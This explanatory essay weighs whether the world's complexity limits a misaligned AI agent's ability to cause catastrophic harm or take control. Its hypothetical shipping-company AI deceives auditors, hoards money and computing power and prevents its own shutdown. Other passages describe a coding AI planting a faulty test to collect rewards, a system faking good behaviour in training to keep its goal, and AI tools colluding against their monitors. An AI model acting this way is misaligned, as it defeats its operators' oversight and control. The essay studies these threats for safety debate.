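# Does the complexity of the real world protect against dangerous AI agents?

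## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how much harm an AI system could do if it pursued the wrong goals. Part of the disagreement is about the world rather than AI. Economies, wars and crowds are hard to predict, and some researchers argue that this would prevent any machine from controlling them according to a plan. Others reply that a capable machine could work around what it cannot predict, or do great damage without predicting very much.

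Suppose a shipping company puts an AI system in charge of its finances, with access to its accounts and email and the power to hire contractors. The developers meant the system to raise profits, but training produced one that gathers money and computing power under its own control and prevents people from switching it off. An AI system like this, which pursues ends its developers and users did not intend, is called a misaligned agent. To get far, it would have to move money through markets that shift daily, deceive auditors, outlast rivals, and keep going for years while laws, technology and people's suspicions change. The question is whether the complexity of the world would stop it.

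The argument that it does runs as follows.

1. Catastrophic harm requires steering large systems, such as economies or governments, over long periods.
2. Steering of that sort requires an accurate world model, meaning information held by the agent that predicts what will follow from each action in each situation.
3. The world is too complex for any agent to have such a model.
4. So catastrophic harm is out of any agent's reach.

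The conclusion follows from the three premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them. Premises 2 and 3 both need to define "accurate", and by the same standard, because a map can be accurate enough for driving but useless for laying a sewer.

### Acting, predicting and correcting

An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them to pursue a goal, such as a robot vacuum cleaner. A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose an action based on its goal and what it has observed. For example, a driver's policy at an amber light might be to brake unless the car is already too close to stop. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) formally defines a policy as a rule that assigns to every finite history of events the agent's next action, or probabilities for the possible next actions. A "goal-conditioned"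 policy also takes the goal as an input, as when a taxi driver at the same junction turns left for the station and right for the airport.

Modern AI agents usually learn their policies rather than having programmers write them by hand. In reinforcement learning, programmers let the agent act, reward good results, and adjust the policy so that the rewarded behaviour becomes more frequent, much as an owner trains a dog with treats. Because the reward can come late, an agent may learn steps that look wrong when it takes them. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman give the example of sacrificing a queen in chess.

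A town resident uses a world model to say where a side street leads without walking down it. In mathematical work, the world model is usually an estimate of P(s′ | s, a), the probability that taking action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*. *General agents contain world models* (2025) studies agents in an environment described by such probabilities, with a finite number of states, rules that stay the same over time, and no goal fixed in advance.

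Engineers use the term more loosely. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that it covers predictive models of how a system moves, simulators learned from data, and models that generate future observations and actions together. Zhu also argues that predicting the world and choosing actions do not require separate models. This matters for premise 2 because an agent could hold the relevant information without having any component an engineer would call its world model. Engineers do distinguish model-based agents, built to predict consequences and plan with those predictions, from model-free agents, trained to act directly. Whether model-free agents end up with a world model anyway is disputed.

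An agent can also act well with little prediction. It can use a heuristic, a simple rule for deciding or predicting that deliberately ignores some of the available information. For example, a tourist might pick the restaurant with the most locals in it without reading a menu. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued that such rules can sometimes predict better than methods that use more information. An agent can also use feedback, which means correcting its actions by observing results instead of predicting them all in advance. People do this when they adjust the temperature of a shower by turning the tap, waiting, and turning it back a little. The more an agent can do with heuristics and feedback, the less plausible premise 2 becomes.

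### Four things called complexity

The word "complex" in premise 3 covers at least four obstacles, and they would limit an agent in different ways.

Sometimes there are too many possibilities to compute. A courier who has to visit fifty addresses and return to the first can choose among roughly 3 × 10⁶² routes. Even if the courier knows every distance exactly, there isn't enough time to compare all the routes, and no existing computer could check them all either. But a faster machine can search more of them, and a courier who always drives to the nearest unvisited address will usually get a tolerable route without any search.

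Chaos is a different problem. In a chaotic system small differences grow exponentially, so that two nearly identical starting points soon lead to quite different results. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, set this against the old idea of the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace that a vast enough intelligence, given the exact state of the universe, could calculate its whole future. Nobody ever has the exact state. If an initial error ε grows as ε·e^(λt), where λ is the rate of growth, it reaches the largest error the forecaster can tolerate, Δ, at time

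t = (1/λ) · ln(Δ/ε).

How far ahead a chaotic system can be predicted grows only with the logarithm of the initial measurement's precision, so better measurement extends the forecast surprisingly little. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* quotes a figure for a pinball machine, in which the uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk. At that rate, a measurement a thousand times finer would let a player foresee only about four more collisions.

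Heninger and Johnson write that after about ten days, simulations of the atmosphere do worse than a guess from the local climate record. Ten days is therefore roughly the weather's prediction horizon, the time beyond which a forecast is no better than the system's long-run average. The average can still be useful after that. Nobody knows whether it will rain on a given day next July, but July in London will almost certainly be warmer than January. Some chaotic systems lack even that regularity, because their statistics also change unpredictably.

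An agent may also not know what its options are, what could come of them, or how likely each outcome is. The standard discussion, from the statistician Savage's *Foundations of Statistics* (1972), begins with a cook making an omelette. Five good eggs are in the bowl, and a sixth, unbroken, may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. Three options and two possible states of the egg give six outcomes, ranging from a six-egg omelette to five ruined eggs. Once the cook has listed them all and judged how likely the egg is to be rotten, choosing is easy.

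Savage connected this way of deciding with the proverb "Look before you leap". Taken to its limit, it would require a person to consider every possible plan for the rest of their life, in light of everything that might turn out to be true, and to choose one now. Savage called that ridiculous, and thought it beyond human power even for planning a picnic or playing chess. The rules of chess fix every legal move and result, so the difficulty is the number of possibilities, as it was for the courier. Planning a picnic is hard for a different reason, which is that some possibilities may not occur to anyone beforehand, such as a guest bringing a dog, the road to the lake being closed, or somebody suggesting a swim.

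The opposing proverb is that you can cross that bridge when you come to it. Savage meant that people pick out a piece of their situation small enough that they can look before they leap within it. He called this piece a small world, and could give no general rule for choosing one beyond using judgment and experience. A small world can leave out things that affect the decision. If a man called Jones is choosing between a sedan, a convertible and keeping a thousand dollars, he seems to face three certain outcomes. But the convertible is worth its fragility only if he gets to take a long holiday somewhere warm, and he would want neither car if illness in the family were about to use up the money.

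Later writers made the two proverbs into names for two sorts of situation. For the economist Binmore (2007), in *Rational Decisions in Large Worlds*, a person is in a small world if it is always feasible to look before leaping. In a large world, as another version of the same paper, *Making decisions in large worlds*, puts it, there are bridges that nobody can cross before coming to them. This has become the common usage. A small world is a situation in which the agent knows all the options, outcomes and probabilities, and in a large world it does not. *Are rational actor models rational outside small worlds* contrasts a manufacturer looking for the can design that uses the least tin, which is a small-world problem, with one designing the flight controls of an aircraft, which is a large-world problem because nobody can list all the conditions the aircraft will meet. (Savage's own "grand world"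 is something else again, the single all-inclusive decision about how to live, from which people carve their small worlds.)

Finally, people change their behaviour in response to predictions, whereas the weather does not. When a navigation app sends all drivers down the same shortcut, it soon becomes no faster than the main road, and drivers change their routes again. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, cite the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control. They use it to criticise AI benchmarks, but it applies equally to an agent that tries to manage people by exploiting their habits, because customers, regulators and opponents notice what the agent is doing and change those habits.

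Real systems combine these obstacles. A stock market has chaotic swings, events nobody thought to list, and traders who respond to one another's strategies. Landgrebe, who runs an AI company, and Smith, a philosopher, define complex systems more strictly. In a review of their book, the philosopher Simon (2023) counts seven features in their definition, including chaos, a changing set of parts, a steady supply of energy that keeps the system from settling down, and a shifting boundary with its surroundings. An argument that works for a system with all seven features may fail for one with only two or three.

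### A strong version and a weak version

People who think complexity protects us make different claims. The strong version is that an AI agent cannot act competently in the open world at all, however well it plays chess or translates text. The fullest defence of this version is Landgrebe and Smith's book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, which Simon reviews. Its central argument is about the brain: a machine as intelligent as a human would have to emulate the human nervous system, emulation requires a mathematical model that predicts the system's behaviour, and nobody can build such a model of a complex system. Simon separates this "argument from emulation" from an "argument from coping". According to the latter, humans cope with environments too complex to model, but a machine could cope with them only by modelling them, so it cannot cope. The argument from coping is the one that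 bears on premise 3.

*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects to arguments from chaos in general that, if "superintelligence" is replaced with "humans", they would show that humans cannot carry out plans either. Landgrebe and Smith have an answer, because they apply premise 2 only to machines. A computer executes algorithms, which implement mathematical models, so it has no basis for responding where there is no adequate model. Landgrebe and Smith hold that the human brain can respond suitably to such situations without any preparation. Their position therefore depends on a difference between brains and computers as well as on the complexity of the world.

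In the weak version, an agent may act competently but would not have a decisive edge over people who use AI tools themselves. Barak and Edelman defend this version for long-term strategy. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor likewise describe a world with advanced AI in which control stays mainly with people and organizations. For this version, premise 3 has to become the comparative claim that no agent can have a world model much better than the one available to people with AI tools. The conclusion then weakens to the claim that no agent could prevail against such people.

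That does not establish safety. Whether an agent can act competently, whether it has an edge over humans, and whether it can do lasting harm on a large scale are separate questions. An agent with no edge over humans might still do such harm, just as an arsonist can burn down a house without being cleverer than the fire brigade. Getting from the weak version to the original conclusion requires the further assumption that an agent must win a contest against prepared people before it can do catastrophic harm.

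Much of the dispute, including the research on heuristics and feedback, is over premise 2. Critics reply that an agent can often set up a situation so that it does not need to predict the difficult parts. For example, according to a passage quoted in the discussion of *You can't predict a game of pinball*, professional players keep the ball away from the parts of the board where its motion is chaotic by catching it on the flippers and sending it up a ramp that scores well and returns it to them.

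Tests of AI agents on unfamiliar or long tasks can challenge premises 2 and 3 together. If an agent succeeds at something that was supposed to be too complex to model, either it had a good enough world model, which counts against premise 3, or it did not need one, which counts against premise 2. The result stated in the title of *General agents contain world models* would favor the first explanation. If sufficiently general agents must have a world model, premise 2 gains support, and each success by such an agent is evidence against premise 3 for the environment where it succeeded.

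The relevant tests of the weak version compare agents with people who have their own AI tools. AI Impacts, a research group, argues that an agent could still have an advantage in a chaotic system, even if no one can do better than follow a heuristic. Finding the right heuristic and knowing how to use it may take a great deal of skill, and the agent could be better at this than its opponents.

Premise 1 raises the question of how much competence an agent needs to cause harm. Running an economy for decades would take sustained steering, but wrecking part of one might not, and an agent that only needs to cause damage may not need to predict accurately what happens afterwards.

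## The case that complexity protects

The people who make this case mostly discuss whether AI could take control, rather than whether it could cause damage. In a November 2022 essay, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman ask whether an AI system could outmanoeuvre humanity over many years and end up in charge. They expect AI to surpass people at software engineering, hacking, marketing and parts of science within a few decades. For the sake of argument, they also accept that a future system could far outperform every living person across many fields and carry out plans lasting years. But they doubt that it would beat people who have powerful AI tools of their own.

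### Two hypotheses about loss of control

The argument depends on a distinction between short-term and long-term goals. A short-term goal produces something that people can judge on its own merits, such as a design for a bridge, a program that meets a specification, or a list of shares to hold for a week. A long-term goal, such as raising a company's value over a decade, requires a strategy that nobody can assess with confidence until someone has tried it. Taking over the world is a long-term goal that might involve founding many companies, winning elections in several countries and building laboratories in secret.

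For humans to lose control, Barak and Edelman argue, two hypotheses must both be true:

1. There will be a powerful AI with long-term goals.
2. In several key domains, only AIs with long-term goals will be powerful.

The second is necessary because a misaligned system would have to defeat people who also have AI. If short-term systems could find flaws in software, check accounts and detect false information almost as well as a long-term system could, people could defend themselves with tools that have no long-term goals. The misaligned system would have a decisive advantage only if organizations that kept to short-term AI fell far behind, which Barak and Edelman think is unlikely.

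They imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, the other run entirely by AI. An AI adviser can simulate the results of a decision and explain its recommendation in terms the leaders can check, for example that selling a product at a loss would gain market share. An AI chief executive would improve on this only if it found strategies that couldn't be explained in such terms. When a chess program gives up its queen, the only justification may be an enormous tree of moves and replies. A company's board that accepted a strategy with only that kind of justification would have to follow it blindly for years before seeing any benefit.

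Barak and Edelman see little or no evidence that such strategies work outside games. A chess player knows every move the opponent could make, but a company's plan has to survive events nobody anticipated, and the more steps it depends on, the more likely one of them is to fail. They cannot rule out that an AI chief executive might simply have a superhuman gut feeling for business, but in 2022 they found nothing in the successes of deep learning to support the idea.

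### Falling returns to skill

The thought experiment rests on a general claim about prediction. Barak and Edelman draw a curve of forecasting error against time. For the near future, a sophisticated method with plenty of data makes much smaller errors than a rule of thumb. Its error grows as the forecast extends further ahead, and eventually levels off at the error of a simple heuristic. Beyond that point, extra intelligence does not make the forecast more accurate. Weather forecasts follow this pattern, and Barak and Edelman think economic forecasts do too.

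They also cite Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting. He advises forecasters to skip both the "clocklike" questions that a rule of thumb can answer and the "cloud-like" ones on which elaborate statistics do no better than chance, and to focus on those in between, where effort improves forecasts. Gigerenzer's stable-world principle similarly holds that complex models do best when the future resembles the past.

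The curve is a cartoon, as its authors say, and where it levels off depends on what is being predicted. It levels off after about ten days for rain in a particular town, but only after decades for the number of sixty-year-olds in Japan in 2040, because all of those people have already been born. The argument works only if the curve levels off early for whatever a hostile agent would have to predict, and we can't infer that from the weather.

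As evidence about people, Barak and Edelman compare the Swedish army entrance examination scores of men whose jobs involve long-term decisions with those of men in other professions. The scores come from a study by Dal Bó and colleagues.

| Occupation | Mean cognitive score | Standard deviations above average | Yearly earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |
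| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Political scientists | 6.8 | 0.9 | 513 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |

Barak and Edelman reason that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 percent of the population, about three standard deviations above the average. Instead, leaders score a little lower than doctors and economists, though many earn more. Barak and Edelman find it implausible that companies would do better with cleverer chief executives than they now hire, given how much the job pays.

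The data cannot support this conclusion. Boards choose chief executives for a mixture of qualities, including persistence and skill with people, so the average score in the job depends on what else the boards wanted as well as on how much intelligence helps. A more intelligent chief executive may still do the job better, even if chief executives as a group score lower than people in some other professions. To measure the effect of intelligence, a researcher would have to compare chief executives who have different scores but similar experience and similar companies. The table gives some reason to think that intelligence helps, since scores and pay both rise with the size of the firm, and the heads of the largest firms score almost as high as lawyers. None of these groups averages much more than one standard deviation above the mean, so the table is a poor guide to a machine that outperforms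 everyone.

Edelman, posting as benedelman on the forum LessWrong, agreed that this might be the weakest point in the essay. Edelman wrote that good evidence on how intelligence affects long-term planning is hard to find, and that the lack of it was a major source of doubt about the whole thesis. But Edelman also argued that even if cleverer chief executives do perform better, a human with short-term AI tools might get all of that benefit.

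### A training signal that fades

A separate argument concerns how developers would produce an AI with long-term goals in the first place. Suppose an agent learns by reinforcement and receives a reward only after *H* steps, and that each step has a probability *p* of leading to a dead end. It reaches the reward with probability

(1 − p)^H.

If the agent has a one percent risk of failing at each step, it succeeds in 37 percent of attempts at a task of 100 steps, but in only about one of every 23,000 attempts at a task of 1,000 steps. Almost every attempt at the longer task ends without a reward, so the agent has almost nothing to learn from. Barak and Edelman write that the training signal may therefore decrease exponentially with the horizon, the length of the task. AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess and Go, avoided much of this problem because those games allow few legal moves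 and a program can return to an earlier position to try something else, which a company cannot do after a merger.

Barak and Edelman infer that developers will train powerful systems mainly on short-term objectives, and that a system trained this way will reliably acquire a long-term goal only if the goal helps with the short-term objective. For example, suppose an AI that writes code is trained with a reward whenever its code passes a set of tests, and once deployed it also writes the tests for its own later work. It could write one faulty test, accept a low reward now, and collect easy rewards from then on. Barak and Edelman think this worry is unfounded, because training scored each task separately and never rewarded the system for doing worse on one task to do better on the next.

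The fading signal makes long tasks hard to learn from scratch, but it sets no fixed limit on their length. Under the formula, an agent reaches the reward half the time on tasks of about 0.69/*p* steps, so cutting the risk per step from one percent to a tenth of a percent raises that length from 69 steps to 693. Developers can also shorten *H* by giving rewards along the way.

The inference about goals also has a gap. Another participant in the LessWrong discussion suggested that a system with some arbitrary long-term goal might perform well in training so that training would not change the goal. Edelman called this speculative but plausible, and replied that it would have to happen practically every time for the second hypothesis to hold, because otherwise people could use the systems in which it had not happened. That reply is fair as long as people can tell which systems those are.

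### What the authors concede, and where they stand now

Barak and Edelman expect people to use short-term AI for warfare, manipulation and other illicit purposes, as people already have, and they call these risks real but outside the essay's subject. Hacking is short-term by their distinction, because an intruder soon finds out whether an intrusion has worked. Falling returns over long horizons therefore give no protection against an agent that does harm by hacking. They propose to counter hacking with prevention and deterrence, including wider use of formal verification, in which programmers prove mathematically that software meets its specification. They hope short-term AI will make such proofs much easier to produce.

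In the comments, Edelman wrote that the argument should lower some people's estimates of the probability of catastrophe but does not rule catastrophe out. The essay had suggested that people might extract useful short-term components from a dangerous long-term system, but Edelman now thought this would probably be extremely hard. Edelman also expected companies to deal with misaligned AI as they deal with dishonest accounting, because misaligned AI would cost them money. Edelman would find the case for worry convincing if nearly all the harm fell on outsiders, as it does with carbon emissions, but was unsure whether accounting or emissions was the right comparison.

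Neither author appears to have withdrawn the thesis. Barak's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (March 2026) returns to the wider subject without mentioning the earlier essay, and its emphasis is quite different. Barak sees AI capabilities improving exponentially, possibly speeding up as AI helps to develop AI, and thinks that alignment is improving too slowly for the rising stakes. The worst news, in Barak's view, is that governments and institutions are not preparing.

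Barak writes that models so far show no very significant scheming or collusion, which lets people use some models to monitor others. He calls this perhaps the most important good news about AI safety. If models did begin to scheme, people would find it hard even to measure how well aligned they were. The 2022 argument also depends on scheming and collusion staying limited, because AI tools would not help people against a misaligned system if the tools colluded with it.

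### A ceiling in a pinball machine

Barak and Edelman call economies and societies chaotic only in a loose sense. In a calculation for AI Impacts, Jeffrey Heninger works through a case where the limit on prediction is exact. His example is a simplified pinball machine with three round disks at the corners of a triangle on a flat, frictionless board. The ball loses no speed when it bounces, and the player tries to keep it bouncing between the disks for as long as possible. Each disk has a radius *R* of 2 cm, and the gap *L* between neighbouring disks is 5 cm.

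Imagine two balls that set off side by side on parallel paths, a tiny distance *d* apart. They hit the first disk at slightly different places, and because the disk is round, its surface faces a slightly different way at each of them. The difference in angle is at least *d*/*R*, measured in radians. A ball leaves a surface at the same angle at which it arrives, which doubles the difference, so the balls move apart at an angle of at least 2*d*/*R*. By the time they have crossed the gap to the next disk, the distance between them is at least

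d′ = (2L/R) · d = 5d.

Each further bounce multiplies the distance between the balls by at least five. If they start an atom's width apart, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, then 12 bounces multiply that distance by at least 5¹², or about 244 million, which makes it at least 2.4 cm. A player who aimed for the middle of a disk could then miss it.

A player can foresee ln(Δ/ε) / ln 5 bounces, according to the earlier formula for chaotic systems with bounces in place of time. The results below take the largest tolerable error Δ to be the radius of a disk.

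| Error at the start | Bounce by which the error exceeds a disk's radius |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 2nd |
| 1 micrometre | 7th |
| 1 nanometre | 11th |
| width of an atom | 12th |

Going from the first row to the last takes a ten-million-fold improvement in precision and extends the forecast by ten bounces. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle prevents further improvement. Measuring the ball's position more precisely than the width of an atom would make its speed and direction less certain, and the forecast would fail after a similar number of bounces. Heninger allows that a superintelligence might predict better than people do after eight bounces if it built better cameras or more exact machines, but the same limit would apply soon afterwards.

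Weather forecasting shows a similar pattern on a larger scale. Heninger and Johnson note that short-range forecasts have improved at a roughly linear rate. They guess that forecasters have used exponentially more computing power on a problem that gets exponentially harder with each extra day they forecast ahead.

If human behaviour is chaotic in this sense, a superintelligence would find it harder to gain precise, lasting control over a particular person. Heninger and Johnson report that single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically in some circumstances but not in others. Nobody knows whether the whole brain amplifies microscopic disturbances until they change what a person does, though Heninger and Johnson think it likely for some important aspects of behaviour. Such chaos would protect individuals better than crowds. An advertiser can plan a campaign around the fraction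 of readers who will buy the product without knowing whether any given reader will.

The calculation proves only that nobody can predict a ball's path between the disks. Good players score by keeping the ball away from the disks. The question of how far an agent could do the same in business or politics belongs to the opposing case.

### Resources and power

Winning a contest takes more than prediction. In *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, Erik Hoel imagines a machine a hundred times smarter than people at every kind of problem they solve, then puts it in a bad starting position. Hoel, who is not a practised chess player, expects to beat it easily if it has only its king and pawns. In StarCraft, a computer game in which players gather resources and build armies, he thinks a thirty-second head start would probably be enough for the best human players to win consistently. Even if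 the machine thinks a hundred times faster, its mines and factories run at the same speed as its opponent's.

Hoel then describes a game called Conquer the World, in which a lone agent has to defeat every nation on Earth. It is like starting a StarCraft match with a single worker when opponents' bases already cover the map. Hoel holds that no strategy can win this game consistently, and that a superintelligence would be smart enough to know this. An intelligent agent can find shortcuts where they exist, but many problems have none.

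These are thought experiments, but a big enough advantage in resources does beat an advantage in skill. The assumed starting position is more doubtful. The shipping company's AI in the earlier example begins with bank accounts, an email address and authority to hire people, and the more work companies hand over to such systems, the less those systems resemble a single worker on a hostile map. The word "consistently" also weakens the conclusion, because a plan that fails nineteen times in twenty would probably succeed at least once if many systems tried it.

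In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the danger lies in power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, and that intelligence is the wrong thing to measure. Modern people can alter the planet's climate, which their distant ancestors could not do with much the same brains. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the difference to knowledge and tools, and they consider AI one more tool.

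On this view, a loss of control takes two steps. First AI systems become more capable, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect to continue indefinitely, and then capable systems gain power. People who fear superintelligence tend to regard the second step as unstoppable and try to ensure that powerful AI has good intentions. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent AI from gaining the power. They propose methods engineers already use, such as giving each system access only to what its task requires, monitoring it while it works, and installing circuit breakers that halt it when it crosses a safety threshold. The shipping company could let its AI prepare payments of any size but send only small ones.

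Such limits can work even if the world is predictable, as long as people keep them in place. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge a constant temptation to let AI do whole jobs with less supervision, but they expect the resulting errors to discourage companies from doing so.

### Errors that nobody can remove

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI could become much more capable than people who use AI. It did in chess, because speed of calculation is decisive there, and a human partner can now hardly improve on the computer's moves. They think few real tasks are like this. According to Narayanan's slides for a World Bank talk, based on the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, chess players are limited by computation, medical researchers by knowledge, and writers by the task itself.

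Where a task has a high "irreducible error", chance determines so much of the result that nobody can do very well. A small calculation shows why skill then earns little. Suppose an event has probability *p*, a forecaster gives it probability *f*, and the penalty is the squared difference between *f* and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The average penalty is

p(1 − p) + (f − p)².

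If an event's true probability is 70 percent, a perfect forecaster still receives an average penalty of 0.21, and one who is off by ten percentage points receives 0.22. Most of the penalty comes from the uncertainty of the event itself, which no forecaster can reduce.

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting political events such as elections. They also predict that it will not outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They are unimpressed by tests in which an AI persuades people to accept a claim they lose nothing by believing, or to give a £20 bonus to charity, since people often give to charity anyway.

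The predictions have the merit of being testable, but the reasoning behind the first has a weakness. The true probability in the formula depends on what information is available. An election that looks like a coin toss in March may be nearly certain after good polling in October. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor accept this and deny that irreducible error is a fixed number. They expect better data and training to improve forecasts, perhaps with AI's help. But they claim that trained teams with fairly simple tools can extract nearly everything the data contain, so more computation gives no decisive advantage. Nobody can measure how much those teams leave unextracted. Small advantages can also add up over many decisions. A casino makes money at single-zero roulette with an edge of under three percent on each bet.

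The guide also claims more broadly that many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI, in institutions, laws and access to resources, and that a system cannot remove them by improving its own design. Narayanan and Kapoor add in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI begins to improve itself recursively.

Their latest statements narrow the range of dangers the thesis covers. In May 2026, in the newsletter that continues the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they explain that AI will change the economy slowly because companies have to build products, reorganize work and satisfy regulators. An attacker doesn't have to wait for these steps. The risk from misuse depends instead on whether a new capability helps attackers more than defenders, and on how well society has prepared. They were writing about people who misuse AI, but a misaligned agent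 that set out to do damage would not need to wait either.

### Whether any algorithm could cope

Unlike everyone discussed so far, Landgrebe and Smith deny that machines could act competently in the world, because they think a computer can cope only with what someone can model. *General agents contain world models* lends some support to a milder version of their view, since an agent that must learn a model of its environment will struggle where the environment is hard to learn.

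In *Naturalizing relevance realization* (2024), the biologist Johannes Jaeger and colleagues use a different argument to reach a conclusion close to Landgrebe and Smith's. Before anyone can reason about a problem, they have to decide what is relevant to it. Savage could give no general rule for this, and Jaeger and colleagues argue that none exists. An algorithm works on a problem that somebody has already defined, whereas living things have to pick out what matters in an undefined situation to stay alive. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that no algorithm can completely capture this ability.

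Even if an algorithm cannot capture it completely, a machine might still do it well enough, just as a listener can learn a tune from a recording that does not completely capture the concert. To show that machines are harmless, Jaeger and colleagues would also need to show that a dangerous agent could not do without the part an algorithm misses.

Some evidence against the strong version comes from people with no interest in exaggerating what AI can do. In May 2026, in the newsletter that follows up the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan, Kapoor and three colleagues examined Google's report that a team of AI agents had built an operating system for about $900. They objected that Google's "single prompt" ran to many thousands of lines and that the company had released neither the prompt nor the code. But they still counted the experiment among the growing evidence that agents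 can work on certain kinds of tasks for very long periods without getting stuck or confused. How much this counts against Landgrebe and Smith depends on how open the task was. Simple operating systems are a common project for computer science students, so the agents could have found many finished examples online.

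## The case that complexity does not protect

Critics of the argument from complexity make two replies. One denies premise 3, saying that an agent's model of the world can be good enough without being exact. The other denies premise 2, saying that an agent can often steer a system it cannot predict. Similarly, a sailor can cross a rocky bay with a slightly wrong chart, or with no chart by measuring the depth every few metres. The two replies need separate evidence, because showing that an inexact model is good enough does not show that an agent can succeed without predicting the system.

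### Good enough answers to hard problems

In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the writer Gwern Branwen makes the reply about modelling. Branwen's opponents infer limits on AI from computational complexity theory, which studies how quickly the work of solving a problem grows with the problem's size. One of them, Ramez Naam, observed that a dollar buys trillions of times more computing power than it did in the 1950s, yet simulating molecules is still hard.

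Branwen breaks the argument that complexity protects against dangerous AI into steps and considers every one questionable or false. The first step is that most tasks an intelligent agent faces belong to classes in which the work grows explosively as the problem gets larger, so any agent can solve only small cases. The second is that the best agent can therefore solve cases only slightly larger than its rivals can. The last is that this earns it slightly larger rewards, which make little difference in the long run.

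The theorems usually apply to methods that must find the best answer, with certainty, in every case. An agent rarely needs that much. It can use a method that is slow only in unusual cases, or accept an answer slightly worse than the best one.

The courier with fifty addresses has a small version of the travelling salesman problem, which belongs to one of the hard classes. In December 2024 the computer scientist Keld Helsgaun received a table of walking times between 81,998 bars in South Korea and looked for the shortest round trip to all of them. The University of Waterloo's *korea81998* gives the number of possible routes as roughly 2 followed by 367,308 zeros. Within an hour Helsgaun had found one that takes 15,399,990 seconds, or about 178 days. The next day he merged 47 good routes into one that takes 15,386,177 seconds. This route was nearly four hours, or 0.09 percent, shorter than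 the first, and it turned out to be the shortest possible. According to the University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation*, the whole project, including the proof, took three months and would have taken about 44 years on a single processor core.

To prove that no shorter route exists, the researchers first let the walker split at a junction, with half going down each road. This makes the problem much easier, and because it only adds possibilities, the shortest split journey cannot be longer than the shortest real one. The researchers then add rules that every real route satisfies, such as that no group of bars may form a closed loop cut off from the rest. These rules raise the minimum length. The researchers also divide the possible routes into smaller sets and repeat the process, until the minimum reaches the length of their best route. If they stop before then, the gap between the two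 lengths shows how much shorter, at most, any other route could be.

Nobody has proved which route through 1,904,711 places around the world is the shortest. But the University of Waterloo's *World TSP* shows that the best known route is at most 0.0471 percent longer than the shortest. A route Helsgaun found in 2003 was only 0.02 percent longer than the record set in October 2025.

Branwen is right, then, that a problem can be extremely hard to solve exactly and easy to solve nearly optimally. But the same figures support the weak version of the argument from complexity. If existing software finds a route within a tenth of a percent of the best, a far more intelligent planner would have almost no advantage on that task over people who use the software. The example also concerns a small world, in which the table lists every walking time, the bars stay where they are, and nobody closes a street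 to delay the walker.

An agent can also replace a hard problem with an easier one. A robot may be worse than a person at navigating a warehouse, so the owner sticks barcodes to the floor. Naam cited some cases of protein folding as exponentially hard problems. AlphaFold 2 has since predicted the shapes of about 200 million proteins by learning from known structures, without simulating the physics of folding.

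The US National Security Agency is the example most relevant to a misaligned agent. Good encryption may be impossible to break by calculation, but documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the agency got around it. Branwen recounts that it intercepted computers in the post to plant hardware in them, tapped the cables between companies' data centres, and obtained keys through legal orders. The difficulty of the mathematics had little to do with whether a system was secure. A misaligned agent that needs a password can likewise try asking an employee for it.

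### Small advantages that add up

The later steps of the argument assume that a slightly better solution earns only a slightly better result. Branwen replies that competition often magnifies small differences. A horse can win the whole prize by a fraction of a second. Shipping companies keep only a few percent of their revenue as profit, so a company that removed the last one or two percent of waste from its routes would have a major advantage over its rivals.

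Small advantages can also accumulate. The chess player Magnus Carlsen reached a peak rating of about 2882, and in 2016 the program Komodo had a rating of 3358. The standard formula gives Komodo an expected score per game of

1 / (1 + 10^((2882 − 3358)/400)) ≈ 0.94.

If every game ended in a win or a loss, Komodo would win about 94 percent of single games but 99.8 percent of five-game matches.

However, a player can lose some games and still win the match, whereas many plans fail if a single step fails. An agent with the same 94 percent chance of success at each of twenty steps completes such a plan only 29 percent of the time. Small advantages therefore add up only if the agent can survive its failures, which depends on who notices them.

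Branwen concludes that complexity theory shows at most that neither humans nor AIs are omnipotent. Deriving a limit on AI from it would require tracing how computing power affects performance, and then economic or military results. The same analysis would be needed to show that AI would be overwhelmingly powerful.

### Plans that work whatever happens

A plan to steer events might not depend on the things nobody can predict. Savage's cook does not know whether the sixth egg is rotten, but breaking it into a saucer works either way, though it leaves a saucer to wash. Similarly, the shipping company's AI would not have to forecast which bank will fail if it spread its money across ten of them.

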